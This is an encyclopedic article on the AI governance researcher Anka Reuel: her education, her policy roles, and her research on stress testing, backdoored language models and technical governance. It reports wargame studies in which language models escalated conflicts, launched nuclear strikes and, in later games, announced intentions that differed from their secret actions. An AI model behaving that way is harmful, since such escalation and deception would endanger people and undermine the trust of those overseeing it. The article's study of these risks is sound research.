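# Anka Reuel: education, research and AI policy work

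## Education, doctorate and policy posts

Anka Reuel is a German computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how to test AI systems and how technical work can support AI policy. She is known for BetterBench, an assessment of the quality of AI benchmarks, and as first author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a long list of research questions. She also served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out how model providers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. She has also published as Anka Reuel-Lamparth and as Ann-Katrin Reuel, the name on a paper about AI ethics boards listed on her dblp bibliography page, *Anka Reuel*.

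A few terms come up throughout her career. AI governance means the rules, institutions and practices through which people steer the development and use of AI within companies, within countries or between states. Technical AI governance is the technical analysis and tools that help people make, apply and enforce those rules. For instance, a law requiring a company to test its model for dangerous abilities achieves little if nobody knows how to run the test. Responsible AI is work on making AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable in practice. An evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do or what harm it may cause. A benchmark is a common kind of evaluation in which researchers compare models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If a model scored well on medical exam questions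 but gave patients poor advice, the exam would be a poor measure of clinical usefulness.

### Education

According to Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for her talks, Reuel earned a bachelor's degree in economics from the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university, in 2015, a master's degree in management and strategy from the London School of Economics in 2016, and a master's degree in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania in 2020. The Belfer Center's profile *Anka Reuel* confirms the two master's degrees but gives no years. This account therefore relies on the agency, which promotes its speakers, for the Hagen degree and all three dates.

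The Pennsylvania date is also doubtful because the Carnegie Council's profile *Anka Reuel* lists the university's Outstanding Academic Award for 2022 among her honours. Universities mostly give academic awards to students who are enrolled or about to graduate, so the award fits better with a degree finished in 2022, shortly before she began at Stanford. She may have enrolled in 2020, but that is a guess, and her graduation year is still uncertain.

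She also taught and did research at Pennsylvania. According to The Org's *Anka Reuel*, a directory page and a weaker source than a university record, she was lead teaching assistant for a graduate course in deep learning, teaching assistant for a course on crowdsourcing, and research assistant in natural language processing. The page also lists her as co-founder of a small German partnership, where she managed engineers building a personal trainer based on machine learning. The page gives no dates for these posts. Her scholarships came from the German National Academic Foundation, the Hans Weisser Stiftung and the German Academic Exchange Service, according to the Carnegie Council.

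### Doctorate at Stanford

Stanford admitted Reuel to its doctoral programme in computer science in autumn 2022, according to its *School of Engineering* directory. In her statement of interests there, she writes that AI systems are advancing quickly, but few researchers study the technical side of AI ethics, and developers spend too little time on the harm that complex autonomous systems might do. She wanted to work on that gap from both the technical and the governance side.

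Reuel has two advisers. Mykel Kochenderfer directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which develops algorithms for decision-making under uncertainty in areas such as air traffic and automated driving. Sanmi Koyejo leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research Lab, which studies how to make machine learning trustworthy and how to apply its findings to policy.

Koyejo's group has studied questions close to Reuel's later work on benchmarks. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference, for research on whether the "emergent abilities" of language models are a mirage. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones suddenly seem to have it. The scoring rule can create this apparent jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and only a fully correct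 answer earns credit. The expected score is then *p* to the tenth power. When *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the score jumps from about 3% to about 35%, while scoring each digit separately would show steady improvement. A policymaker who saw only the all-or-nothing score could easily conclude that the model had changed abruptly.

Koyejo probably became Reuel's adviser after she started. A Carnegie Council profile from around the 2023–24 academic year names only Kochenderfer and his laboratory, while the Belfer Center, whose fellowship began later, names both advisers. The Carnegie Council describes her aim as helping organisations put responsible AI into practice. By the time of the Belfer profile, she was asking more specific questions about how to ensure the validity and quality of benchmarks, which technical tools could support governance, and what a technical consensus between countries might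 look like.

For 2023–24 she held a graduate fellowship at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), an interdisciplinary institute that publishes the AI Index discussed below. In March 2025, Reuel (2025) shared a Bluesky post that still introduced her as an HAI Graduate Fellow, so the fellowship may have run longer, or the title may have stayed in use after it ended. Champions Speakers also lists a Stanford Interdisciplinary Graduate Fellowship in 2024.

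### KIRA

Reuel's main link to German AI policy is KIRA, the Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (Centre for AI Risks and Impacts), an independent think tank in Berlin. Its entry in Germany's public lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists its aims as studying the social effects of advanced AI, explaining the technology to policymakers and the public, and holding workshops for researchers, politicians, companies and civil society. In 2025 KIRA received between 170,001 and 180,000 euros in donations, about two thirds of it from the GTR Foundation, and had the equivalent of 2.25 full-time staff working on lobbying.

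KIRA's first listed cause was the EU's AI Act. Early drafts of the law dealt with narrow systems such as driver assistance. KIRA lobbied for the law to also cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. It wanted binding transparency and evaluation duties for the providers of such models, not only for the businesses that use them. When EU negotiators agreed on a text with duties of this kind in December 2023, KIRA urged the German government to vote for it. The Code of Practice that Reuel later helped to draft explains how providers can meet such duties. Her work on the code and KIRA's lobbying share a subject, but her name does not appear in the register entry, and her tasks at KIRA are not on public record.

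The Carnegie Council and AI Speakers Agency's *Anka Reuel* both describe Reuel as a "founding member" of KIRA. Calling her a "co-founder" would go further than the evidence, since Founders Pledge's *Daniel Privitera* and AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera* both call Privitera, KIRA's executive director, "the founder". AI Speakers Agency's *Anka Reuel* also mentions her membership of a working group on AI fairness at an organisation called ThinkTech.

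All the datable evidence of KIRA's work falls within Reuel's doctorate, which suggests that she did not work on German policy before leaving for California. KIRA entered the lobby register on 2 January 2024, more than a year after she began at Stanford. It must have existed somewhat earlier, since it describes lobbying over the scope of the AI Act before the December 2023 agreement, but the Deutscher Bundestag publishes no founding date. KIRA's work may have started before her doctorate, but no dated evidence supports this.

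KIRA has since turned to other causes. In March 2025 it sent the German government a proposal for a state AI security institute, a scientific body without regulatory powers that would study AI-related threats to national security. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an institute for AI safety and security. They connect the decision to a commitment Germany made in the 2024 Seoul Declaration, so KIRA's proposal may have had little influence on it.

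### The Carnegie Council, the Belfer Center and the AI Index

During her doctorate, Reuel also held posts at two American institutions that work on international affairs. She was a research affiliate of the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative at the Carnegie Council, a New York non-profit concerned with ethics in international relations. The council now lists her as a former affiliate, without dates. It says she worked with members of the Centre for the Governance of AI on how a company could design an ethics board to reduce the risks from its systems, and that she advocates closer collaboration between technical AI safety and AI governance.

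According to The Org, Reuel became a Technology and Geopolitics Fellow at the Belfer Center, the Harvard Kennedy School's international affairs research centre, in September 2024. The fellowship lasted one academic year. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a Stanford course syllabus dated 19 September 2025, describes it as a past fellowship for 2024–25 (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

Her most widely circulated writing from these years is probably in the AI Index, HAI's annual compilation of data on the state of AI. She wrote the text and analysis of the responsible AI chapter in two consecutive editions. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) covered reported AI incidents, how organisations perceive and reduce risks, how consistently developers report results on responsible AI benchmarks, privacy, and transparency. In January 2025 she announced on Bluesky that she was leading the chapter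 again and invited researchers to send in papers, including their own. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) kept the material on incidents, noted the limited adoption of responsible AI benchmarks, and added sections on factual accuracy, academic research and policymaking.

The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists Reuel neither among the more than a dozen contributors to the responsible AI chapter nor among the report's authors. Persily and colleagues still introduced her as the chapter's lead researcher in September 2025, so she either left the role after that or kept the title from the earlier editions. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) finds that results on responsible AI benchmarks are still rare for frontier models, the most advanced ones. Reuel was also lead writer of the AI chapter in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Stanford Emerging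 Technology Review.

### Teaching

On 14 November 2024, Reuel gave a guest lecture on technical AI governance in a Stanford course on AI safety, according to the course schedule (Stanford University, 2024). From 10 January to 14 March 2025, she taught what she described on Bluesky as her "first own course", an introduction to AI governance at Stanford. She shared the lectures with Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow who works on the safety and interpretability of AI systems.

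The course covered governance at the organisational, national and international levels, and at each level students had to ask whether existing technology could provide the technical measures that a rule presupposes. According to Stanford University's course page, Reuel's lecture on evaluations began with problems in current practice: other researchers cannot reproduce results, tests lack validity, and developers compare models without checking whether the differences are statistically significant. It then covered the legal risk to outside researchers, who may breach a company's terms of use by probing its model in good faith, and the "safe harbor" provisions that would protect them. Another lecture used the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a case study in governance, and others covered American, European and Chinese regulation and proposals for international bodies. In the last of these, students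 considered whether arrangements for aviation or nuclear energy could serve as models for AI, and whether the proposals were concrete enough for a developer to act on.

In autumn 2025 she taught a larger course with the law professor Nate Persily, the political theorist Rob Reich and Koyejo, open to students of law, computer science, communication and political science. For students outside the law school, 30% of the grade came from a "technical governance lab" that closely resembles her own research. They chose a capability such as deception or persuasion, identified a risk relevant to policy, criticised the existing benchmarks for it, and designed a better evaluation, with data, metrics and a plan for its use in regulation. They could earn extra credit by trying their design on a few models.

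### Position in late 2026

Stanford's directory lists Reuel as a doctoral student, but the entry is undated. The September 2025 syllabus lists her as a PhD candidate, and it is unconfirmed whether she has since finished the degree. Her posts at the Carnegie Council and the Belfer Center have ended, as has her work as vice-chair, and the 2026 AI Index was published without her. She was a founding member of KIRA, but it is doubtful that she still has a role there, because she was not among the three people the think tank named in June 2026 as lobbying on its behalf.

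## Research on decisions made by AI systems

Several of Reuel's papers from before and during her doctorate concern AI systems that make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. This is a form of decision-making under uncertainty, in which an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, has to choose without knowing for certain what will follow.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *s* (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions *a*, the transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of reaching each next state, and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy maximises the expected total reward:

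E [ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which takes 5 minutes when clear and 20 when blocked, or a long route that always takes 10. If the short route is blocked one time in five, it takes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, so the robot should take it. When nobody knows the probabilities beforehand, the agent can learn a policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

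### Stress testing for ethical dilemmas

Reuel's first paper on such agents, written with Mark Koren, Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer, appeared at an online AI safety workshop in February 2022, according to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022). She began at Stanford some months later, and Kochenderfer became one of her advisers there. The slides for the talk list a University of Pennsylvania email address for her, which fits a master's degree finished in 2022.

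*Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas* (Reuel, 2022), a set of slides, starts from the observation that autonomous systems may face situations with no clearly ethical course of action. Reuel and her co-authors proposed keeping self-driving cars out of such situations, whereas much of the debate is about what a car should do once it is in one. Engineers would need to know which chains of events lead to a dilemma, and the team wanted to find these with adaptive stress testing (AST), a method for finding failures in simulation.

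The first step is to define a dilemma precisely enough for a computer to recognise one. The designers write down a set of ethical rules, such as "don't harm humans". An action is unethical if it violates at least one rule, and a state is a dilemma if every available action is unethical. In symbols, the set of dilemmas is

*D* = { *s* : every action *a* available in *s* violates at least one rule }

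The second step is the search. Checking every possible course of events takes too long in a large system, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* explains, so testers usually run simulations and accept that they may miss something. Purely random simulation is wasteful, though, because failures of a well-built system are rare. Adaptive stress testing treats the search itself as a Markov decision process. The system under test keeps its own policy, and a second agent, the tester, controls the chance elements around it, for example how a pedestrian moves or how much noise a sensor picks up. In its standard form, the tester looks for the disturbances *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that

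maximise Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), subject to *s*ₙ ∈ *E*

Here *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of a disturbance in the current state, and *E* is the set of events the tester wants to reach. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the solution is the most likely path to failure. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this if it receives log *p* as its reward at every step and a large penalty whenever a run ends without reaching an event in *E*. Suppose a collision can happen either when a pedestrian steps out (probability 0.01) while a cyclist blocks the next lane (0.05), or when three separate sensors fail (0.01 each). The first path has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and the second 1 in a million, so the tester should report the first.

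Researchers first used the method on collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, discovered likelier failures than an older search technique, and more efficiently. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the method as a way to find failures without simplifying the scenario. Reuel and her co-authors set *E* = *D*, so that the algorithm searches for the likeliest path to a dilemma instead of a crash. If the path always began with the car passing a parked van at full speed, engineers could make the car slow down there, well before the dilemma arose.

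The slides contain a "toy simulator idea" as the test scenario and no experimental results, so the work is best treated as a proposal. They also list what was missing: simulators for ethical decisions, well-defined rules for each context, and a way to account for the later effects of a decision. The lack of well-defined rules seems the most serious gap. The definition gives all rules equal weight, so a car that could avoid a child only by crossing a solid line would count as being in a dilemma if "obey traffic law" was among the rules, although few drivers would hesitate to cross it. With too few rules, real dilemmas would go unnoticed. Closing off the most likely path also does not make the other paths safe.

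### Fairness and planted triggers

Reinforcement learning also raises ethical questions in education. In 2023 Allen Nie, Reuel and Emma Brunskill published a short paper on a maths tutor that uses reinforcement learning to personalise its teaching. Reuel's dblp page lists it under the late-breaking results of an education conference. They studied how the personalisation affected different subgroups of students, since an average can easily hide these effects. For example, if 80 of 100 students gain ten points and the other 20 lose five, the class gains seven points on average. An algorithm that maximises the average would select this outcome over one in which every student gains six.

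Reuel and Devin Ma published *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, in 2024. Fairness is harder to define for a series of decisions than for a single one, because each decision can affect the next. For example, a bank that refuses a loan changes the applicant's financial position, which is part of the evidence for its next decision. A rule that treats two groups alike at every step may therefore still let the gap between them grow.

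Reuel and Max Lamparth also studied language models with "backdoors", which behave normally until a certain word or phrase appears in their input and then produce what an attacker trained them to produce. In a 2023 preprint that appeared at the FAccT conference in 2024, they analysed the internal mechanisms behind this behaviour and how to edit them.

### The escalation study

The largest of these projects gave language models control of imaginary countries. Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had raised the subject in a workshop paper, *Assessing Risks of Using Autonomous Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Planning*. The full study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), followed in January. Reuel is the third of its six authors, and the version published at FAccT that June lists the first three as equal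 contributors. The subject was topical because the US Department of Defense had reportedly tested five language models on military planning in 2023.

Each game had eight nations named after colours, with goals and histories loosely modelled on real countries. Red, for example, was a superpower that did not recognise Pink's independence, and Orange wanted to regain its historic borders by any means, including force. One language model played all eight nations. Each game lasted 14 simulated days and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or, in the "neutral" scenario, no incident.

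Each simulated day, the model playing each nation received a description of the world and a list of 27 possible actions, from disarmament and trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three actions and any number of messages. All nations' choices took effect simultaneously. Fixed rules updated variables such as military capacity and GDP, and a separate copy of GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences for the next day. The prompts included a statement that the models' actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

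The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of 2ˣ − 4:

| Severity | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's daily score is the sum of the scores for its actions, and the game's escalation score for that day is the average across the eight nations. One peace offer, one military exercise and one non-violent escalation would give a nation a daily score of −2 + 4 + 12 = 14.

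They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, with ten games per model and scenario, or 150 games in all. GPT-4-Base had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training in which people's ratings steer a model towards helpful and harmless answers. In the neutral scenario, Rivera and colleagues measured the following averages:

| Model | Score on day 1 | Day 8 | Day 14 | Nuclear share of all actions |
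|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.85 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.15 | 22.18 | 26.02 | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 2.17 | 5.10 | 4.28 | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.23 | 4.65 | 4.22 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.80 | 26.52 | 26.50 | 7.08% |

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose the most, by 156% (the paper reports 256%, which is the final score as a percentage of the first). Average scores rose from the first day to the last in every group, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario.

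Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, which the researchers interpreted as an arms race. The wording of the options may have contributed to the increase. The prompt included a warning that disarmament could weaken deterrence, but it listed no drawbacks to building up the military or acquiring nuclear weapons.

A positive average score is weak evidence that a model leans towards conflict, because it takes thirty acts of de-escalation to cancel one nuclear strike. The score also grows with the number of actions. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4-Base made about 20 nuclear strikes per game and GPT-3.5 about one, yet their average scores over the whole game were nearly the same, at 19.1 and 20.9. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions, and the published counts imply that around half of its score came from posturing. The shares of violent and nuclear actions are therefore more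 informative than the score. The paper does include the same analysis with two other scoring scales.

GPT-3.5, playing Red, used a recognisable first-strike argument to justify a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had acquired nuclear weapons. It cited the need to "neutralize their nuclear threat." GPT-4-Base once explained a nuclear attack by writing, "I just want to have peace in the world." In another game, the reasoning it gave was the opening text of *Star Wars*. Reuel and her co-authors warn that such text probably does not reveal why a model chose an action, because the model may only be continuing the story plausibly.

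In the policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) took GPT-4-Base's record as a sign of how important alignment training is. That is plausible, but "escalatory" may be the wrong word for this model. Two of the 27 options were nuclear strikes, so an agent choosing at random would pick one about 7.4% of the time, and GPT-4-Base did so about 7% of the time. Its other choices were not perfectly even, but they were much more even than the other models' choices. Human feedback training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, may simply have failed to play the game.

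### Objections and replies

The game leaves out the delays, accidents and domestic politics that real governments face, and its actions have fixed effects, unlike in real wars. Reuel and her co-authors call the study a proof of concept and advise against extrapolating from it to real crises. Their case for caution does not depend on the game being realistic. They argue that nobody has a reliable way to test how such agents would behave in a real crisis, and that even rare, unpredictable violence is unacceptable there. This seems a good argument against handing over decisions, though it gives little indication of how likely a model would be to start a war.

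The study also had no human players. If diplomats given the same briefings had armed at the same rate, the results could be attributed to the game rather than the models. Reuel and her co-authors reply that people in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious, but those games had different rules. Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider, two of the six authors, later helped compare language models with national security experts in a single US–China crisis game, published in 2024 with Corso among the co-authors. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This supports the original reading, at least for the models of that time.

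It is less clear how much the results depend on the prompts. Rivera and colleagues reran the neutral scenario on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 with seven changes to the set-up, such as removing the nations' goals, banning messages, or telling the models that it was only a simulation. No change had a statistically significant effect on the average score, but with ten games per version, only a large effect would have shown up. Removing the goals did significantly reduce the share of violent and nuclear actions by GPT-3.5. Some nations, such as Red and Orange, were also more violent than others under several models, which suggests that the nations' descriptions were a cause. The scenario was therefore neutral only in that it began before any events had taken place. The researchers answer that a real military would also give its system goals and a history of its rivals. This is fair, but it makes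 the findings depend on the content of those instructions.

### Later wargame studies

All five models are now obsolete, and the figures above show how systems from 2023 behaved. The next generation of models also differed from one another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

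In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more demanding game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. He argues that earlier studies typically used one-off decisions or simplified payoffs and so could not capture reputation and learning. "One-off decisions" hardly describes the escalation study, whose nations interacted for 14 days and could see what the others had done. But Payne's design added a good deal. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more severe one, to imitate an accident.

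Across 21 games, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of those it played, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of games, a figure that does not measure nuclear use. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing.

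Time pressure had a large effect. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of them. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A test without a deadline would have made it look safe. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from that of the scenario. Each model's percentages are also based on only 14 appearances.

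The two studies tested models under different conditions, so comparing them does not show that models have become more warlike. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear weapon in a game that offered trade and alliances with seven other nations, whereas Payne's models fought a single rival in a contest that one of them had to lose. In both studies, models rarely de-escalated, and their behaviour was hard to predict from how they acted under other conditions. Neither study included human players, and Payne writes that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Work on the subject has since moved towards standardised tests such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), which covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

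## Technical AI governance and the EU Code of Practice

Reuel's 2023 governance papers propose new institutions, first within companies and then between states. Since 2024 she has written mainly about the technical tools that such institutions would need and mostly lack.

### Ethics boards

In summer 2022, just before she started at Stanford, Reuel studied AI ethics boards in the CHERI research programme. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines such a board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The paper lists a company's options for the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources, and discusses how these options might affect the risk of large-scale harm.

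Two failures show why the details matter. Google closed an external AI council one week after announcing it because of protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them.

The legal structure of a board involves a trade-off between power and information. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but a company that ignores them risks only a claim for breach of contract, and few companies are likely to sign even such a contract. An internal board learns more about the company, but management can dissolve it. The only board with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues found was Meta's Oversight Board, whose powers cover content moderation.

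Voting rules also affect how easily a board can act. Suppose seven members of a ten-person board attend a meeting. If a decision needs a majority of those present, four votes are enough. If it needs a majority of all members, it takes six, so two opponents can block it. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds bias a board towards inaction. Inaction is safer when a release must wait for the board's approval than when it goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it.

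The paper describes ethics boards as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company. This can backfire if other teams rely on the board and check less carefully. The paper contains no data on whether boards reduce harm, and the Axon case suggests that a board achieves little when the company does not want to listen.

### The call for an international agency

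Reuel first publicly called for an international AI agency in *The Economist* on 18 April 2023. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, she and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" with support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academia.

The agency would work on policy and technology together. For example, an employer could give ChatGPT a candidate's entire file and ask for a verdict, and nobody could ensure that the answer was unbiased. The agency would decide what to do about such uses and develop tools for auditing them. It would also measure how much misinformation exists and how much of it comes from AI, and consider how to penalise people who spread it widely. Marcus and Reuel named two precedents without choosing between them: the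 International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which advises states that make their own laws.

Marcus recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, privately backed the idea before a US Senate hearing that May and then, to Marcus's surprise, told the senators he supported it.

Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* mainly objects to the agency's potential role in policing misinformation. Even if the agency only advised, a government could cite its experts when punishing speech it disliked. The article proposing the agency included no safeguard against this, so the objection seems fair. The think tank also argues that nuclear inspection has finite, measurable goals, whereas countless people use generative AI for purposes nobody can list in advance. This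 argument is weaker against rules for the few companies that build the most advanced models.

Others doubt that a single agency will ever emerge. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions instead. The proposal still has supporters. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (July 2026), the computer scientist Wendy Hall similarly urged UN delegates in Geneva to start building a global agency.

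### Certifying countries instead of companies

Four months after the *Economist* article, Reuel and eleven co-authors published a much more detailed plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. National regulators would supervise the companies. This is close to the aviation model, in which ICAO audits how well states oversee their airlines and the US can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

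To qualify, a country might have to license developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Small states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Having countries do their own inspections where possible also protects trade secrets, since international inspectors could carry knowledge of advanced models from one country to another.

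The incentive to comply comes from trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must adopt these restrictions to be certified itself. This requirement is meant to keep states from leaving enforcement to others, a common problem with treaties because punishing a violator also burdens the state that does it.

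A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *c* be what a state loses by cutting AI trade with an uncertified country, and *L* what it loses if it is shut out of the certified markets. Enforcing the rules pays when

*c* < *L*

If *c* is $2 billion a year and *L* is $50 billion, the state will enforce. If a certified market worth $40 billion to the state then leaves the regime, *c* rises to $42 billion and *L* falls to $10 billion, so the state would do better to stop enforcing. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

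They also acknowledge that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods, and that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on nuclear power or aviation. The plan depends on states first agreeing on minimum standards, which is probably the hardest part. It also assumes that regulators could check whether a company had trained a model on the hardware it declared.

### Rules without tools

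That last assumption conflicts with what Reuel wrote a year later. In *Position*, a paper for the major machine learning conference ICML, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) write that no method exists to verify whether someone is training a large model. They mainly argue that governments are writing rules that existing technical tools cannot carry out.

They compared five policy documents with the state of research: the EU's AI Act, the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. The main gaps were as follows:

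| Area | What governments ask for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The EU wants the training data of high-risk systems to have suitable statistical properties, with attention to bias | An agreed definition of fairness and a standard way to implement it |
| Compute | The EU requires developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; the US order had a similar duty | A way to detect a training run that nobody reports |
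| Models | The EU requires standardised evaluations of the most capable models | Reliable tests, and for many risks any test at all |
| Output | China requires recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream values"; the US order sought ways to identify synthetic content | Controls that users cannot get around, and reliable detection of content without a watermark |

The second half of the paper is about the shortage of technical experts available to regulators. According to a 2017 survey, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, while more than 65% joined companies. Regulators could hire outside auditors, but there were few, and the bodies that write technical standards rely heavily on the industry concerned. Reuel and her co-authors cite the Boeing 737 crashes as a warning. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand a piece of flight software, classified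 it as low-risk and so did not examine it closely.

The argument is more convincing for some gaps than for others. Chips that report their own computations would make the compute rule easier to enforce, but no tool can determine what counts as fair or which values are mainstream. The survey leaves out China's 2023 measures on generative AI for lack of space, and President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Governments might reply that a rule can create demand for a missing tool, so waiting for the tool could take a long time.

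### Open problems in technical AI governance

The position paper ends by promising a research agenda, which followed in July 2024. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes how technical work can show where intervention is needed, help decision-makers compare their options, or provide new ways to enforce rules. Work that only makes AI systems safer or more capable does not count as technical AI governance. Of the paper's 33 authors, only Reuel and Ben Bucknall, the joint first authors, endorse all of it.

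The paper sorts the problems by capacity, meaning something people need to be able to do, and by target, the part of the AI system they need to do it to. Four of the six capacities apply to each target separately. This table gives one example for each combination:

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Find problematic training data | Recognise AI training among other uses of chips | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on society |
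| **Access** | Let auditors see data without exposing private information | Give outside researchers computing power | Let outsiders study a model | Share records of how people use a system |
| **Verification** | Check which data a developer used | Check where chips are | Confirm claims about a model | Make audits verifiable |
| **Security** | Stop users extracting training data | Build tamper-resistant chips | Prevent theft of a model | Detect attacks on a system in use |

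The other two capacities apply to all four targets. "Operationalization" means turning goals and laws into concrete technical requirements. "Ecosystem monitoring" means tracking how AI, its supply chains and its effects develop.

The Belfer Center's profile of Reuel gives the number of open problems in the paper as 89. The final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, has 101 numbered example questions, so the lower number may come from an earlier draft or a different way of counting.

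The search for problematic training data shows how difficult these questions can be. Some data are harmful or illegal in themselves, such as abusive images or pirated books. Other data, such as false claims about vaccines, are a problem because a model may learn to repeat them. A regulator who could identify either kind could fine the developer or demand stronger evidence that the model is safe.

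A developer with the full dataset can find some of this material easily. Social security numbers have a fixed format, so a simple search will catch them. Copyrighted material is harder to find, because someone has to judge how similar two texts are and what the developer intends to do with them. Even a low error rate produces many errors in a large dataset. In a dataset of five billion images, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand would produce about five million false alarms.

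An outside auditor usually has access only to the model. The auditor can test whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a particular text, or look for traces of a hidden mark that a work's creator placed in it beforehand. Reuel and colleagues consider these methods too unreliable so far.

Removing harmful images from a dataset can also make them easier to find. LAION-5B, a large image dataset, consists of web links and descriptions rather than the images themselves. If its maintainers delete the links to harmful images, anyone can identify those links by comparing the old and new versions. The maintainers could hide the changes, but a developer could use the same method to hide questionable data handling from the public. Research may reduce this conflict between secrecy and transparency, but somebody still has to decide how much of each is acceptable.

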